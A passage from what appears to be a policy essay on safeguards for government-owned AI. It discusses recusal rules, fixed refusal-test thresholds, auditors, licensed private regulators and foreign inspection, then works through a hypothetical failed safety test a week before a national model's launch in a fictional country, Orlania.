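In the United States, different departments hold the government's shares in companies. CBS News reports that the Defense Department agreed to buy 10% of Trilogy Metals, a mining company, for $35.6 million, while the Energy Department let Lithium Americas postpone loan payments in return for the right to buy 5% of the company. Some of these companies need federal permits. Putting all the shares in one fund would at least let the public see what the government owned and who managed it.

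Recusal rules keep officials out of decisions in which they have an interest. American criminal law already bars most federal officials from handling matters that affect their own finances. It exempts the president and does not count government shares as an official's personal interest. A wider rule could bar anyone who negotiated or managed a government stake in a company from taking part in decisions about that company or its direct competitors. If the commerce secretary stepped aside, though, the decision would normally pass to a deputy who works for the secretary, so the rule would need to send it to someone outside the department.

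A government that holds shares also faces the insider-trading problem that Trump worried about with Nvidia. Suppose a state fund holds $1 billion of a chipmaker's shares, and officials are about to refuse an export licence, which will cut the share price by 8%. If the fund sells the day before, it avoids an $80 million loss, which the buyers bear instead. A barrier between the two would forbid regulators to share files with the fund and let the fund trade only on dates published months ahead. Company executives often use preset trading plans for the same reason. The barrier would make the fund miss some good prices, and it would not stop officials from granting the licence to protect the shares.

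### What outsiders can see

Publication works only if the result leaves little room for interpretation, so the rules need a fixed pass mark. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes the one China uses for public chatbots. Developers must have a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first bank and no more than 5% of the second.

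Much of the Chinese standard tests for political content, which makes it a poor example for other countries. But a fixed threshold is harder to manipulate than a judgement. Under such a rule, a filter that stopped 90% of the dangerous requests in Orlania would fail, however the director described it. The ministry could train the model on the published questions until it passed, so the regulator would have to keep some questions secret and change them often. It would also have to withhold the exact requests that defeated the model, at least until the ministry had fixed the model.

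National auditors can check whether the tests took place and whether anyone changed the results, but they usually do so after the launch, and governments often ignore their recommendations. *Agency Hygiene* (Bagley, 2010), a reply to Barkow, proposes a way around this. Bagley doubted that Congress would soon rebuild agencies as Barkow proposed, and suggested a body that would investigate regulators for signs of capture and document what it found. In his boldest version, the government would have to carry out the body's recommendations unless Congress formally objected. Bagley would put this body inside the executive branch, which makes sense when the pressure comes from industry, but the audit office is a better place for it when the executive owns the AI.

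Courts can go further and order a government to stop using a system, but they need a claimant who has a right to sue and some evidence. Secrecy can deprive people of both. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not prove that the government was likely to intercept their communications. Someone whom a secret AI model had wrongly listed as a security risk would have the same difficulty.

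Some countries deal with secrecy by giving a few outsiders full access. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who must be a current or former senior judge, oversees inspectors who can examine the intelligence agencies' records. The commissioner reports every year, and the prime minister can remove sensitive passages before publication. An equivalent for military AI would need inspectors who could test models as well as read files. The public would have to trust the commissioner's account of evidence it could not see. That is a weaker safeguard than publication but much better than letting an agency inspect itself. The register of decisions that *Who Can Say No?* proposes would help the commissioner find out which programmes exist.

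Regional governments are another check when the national government holds shares in a private company. Barkow notes that enforcement by American states surged in the 1980s, when the federal government was deregulating. A state attorney general gains nothing when the federal government's shares rise in value. But the federal government can try to stop states from regulating, and an executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

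### Private regulators under licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, propose a different answer to the shortage of experts in government. The government would set the results it wants, such as a limit on accidents, and license private firms or charities to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which could set technical rules, run tests and impose fines. The government would audit the regulators and could withdraw their licences.

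In their example for frontier models, which concerns biological weapons, a panel of experts would license a testing firm only if its methods justified high confidence that an approved model could not help terrorists make certain toxins. Several such firms would compete for developers' business. Hadfield and Clark expect them to do so on cost and efficiency, because a firm that lowered its standards would lose its licence.

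The American bank regulators are an awkward precedent because they relaxed the rules to attract fees, even though they were public agencies with no owners to enrich. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators may collude with their customers. They cite the credit rating agencies, which gave poor investments high ratings before the 2008 crisis and faced no formal government oversight, and the Boeing 737 MAX, where the government left safety work largely to the manufacturer and underfunded its supervision of that work. They think a government can supervise five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 developers, and that rival regulators would report each other's cheating. The outside auditors in the White House accord would also be tempted to be lenient if the companies choose and pay them.

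All of this works only if the government wants the rules enforced. Hadfield and Clark accept that their scheme "cannot fix a lack of political will". If Orlania adopted it, the digital ministry would choose and pay the firm that tested its model, and the same government would decide whether to punish that firm for being too lenient. A small country with one national model would also have too few customers to support several testing firms.

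Hadfield and Clark's scheme could help because private regulators would work across borders, with a separate licence from each country. A testing firm with licences in ten countries would risk its business in the other nine if it passed a dangerous model in Orlania and the other governments found out. The audit office could also choose the firm by lot, so that the ministry could not pick the most obliging one. Clark's employer would have to buy these services, and his article partly argues for leaving much of the work of regulation to private firms. But the firms could add testing capacity that a small government lacks.

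### Inspection by other states

An inspector from another country has no reason to please Orlania's cabinet. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to civilian nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. International inspection of AI is only beginning. The British and American AI institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024, which suggests that two countries could also test each other's national models.

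Foreign inspectors have interests of their own. A country with its own AI industry might exaggerate a rival's faults, and its intelligence service would want to learn how to break into a model that runs another country's hospitals. Orlania might therefore prefer inspectors from an allied country with no competing model.

Governments can also refuse entry. North Korea expelled the nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty weeks later. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, but no member did so in its first 28 years, to 2025. Regularly scheduled tests would be easier to keep up than tests held only on demand, because nobody would have to accuse a friendly government of wrongdoing.

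### Independence and the voters

Barkow concedes that "one person's political pressure is another person's democratic accountability", and that insulating an agency from political pressure means giving up some accountability. Rebecca Slaughter, whose dismissal led to the Supreme Court's ruling, argued that independence allows decisions "on the merits, about the facts". Texas Standard also reports the view of James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations and considers the limits on dismissal unconstitutional.

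For state-owned AI, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Elected politicians should set the standard for how much risk a national model may carry, because voters have a strong claim to decide that. Voters have a much weaker claim to have a minister decide in private whether a particular model met the standard. Politicians can keep the power to overrule the regulator, provided they must do so publicly and in writing. This may hold ministers to account better than a power to dismiss regulators at will, because voters would learn which ministers chose to launch and what the regulator had told them.

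An independent regulator can still be wrong, or so cautious that hospitals wait years for a useful system. A public power to overrule it also gives a way to correct those failures.

### A failed test one week before launch

Suppose Orlania's digital ministry still trains the national model and enforces the AI law, and its laboratory finds the hospital fault a week before the launch.

**Without safeguards**, the engineer tells the head of the laboratory, who tells the director that evening, and the director tells the minister on Tuesday. Perhaps eight people know, all of whom work for the minister. The inspectors have the legal power to block the launch, but the director can take the case away from them, and the minister can replace a director who refuses to do so. The prime minister could overrule the minister but doesn't know about the fault. By Friday the engineers have added their partial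 filter, and the model launches on time. The hospitals will learn of the fault only if somebody uses it against them.

**With three safeguards**, the law has changed in these ways:

- A separate agency under the justice minister must approve the model in writing before anyone outside the ministry uses it. Only the full cabinet can overrule the agency, and every minister who agrees must sign.
- The agency tests the model with its own engineers on its own computers.
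- Every failed test, and every decision to overrule the agency, goes to parliament's audit office the same day. The audit office publishes it within five days without the dangerous details.

The agency's engineer finds the fault on Monday, and by evening the agency's head, the audit office and the digital ministry all know. On Tuesday the digital minister calls the agency's head, who refuses to back down. The justice minister is not allowed to give instructions about individual cases. On Wednesday the digital minister takes the matter to the cabinet, where the health minister learns that the system could help someone break into hospital computers.

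The cabinet can still launch the model, but the safeguards make it politically harder to override the regulator, because the audit office will publish the failed test by Saturday and the opposition will have the names of the ministers who signed. If the cabinet instead waits three weeks for a proper repair, the tax office must keep running its old system at €400,000 a week, or €1.2 million in total. That money is wasted if the agency's engineer made a mistake, so the ministry should be able to demand a second test from a different team.

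The safeguards depend on each other. Without its own testers, the agency has to rely on a report from the ministry's laboratory, and if the report doesn't mention a fault, the agency has no reason to act. Without the approval rule, the agency knows about the fault but has to ask a court to stop the launch, and the court may not sit in time. Without the reports to the audit office, the cabinet can overrule the agency and the public never hears of it.

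A determined government could still try to get around these protections. The digital minister could call the launch a "pilot" in three hospitals, which is why the law applies as soon as anyone outside the ministry uses the model. The cabinet could declare the model a national security system, or accept the delay this time and halve the agency's budget in the spring.
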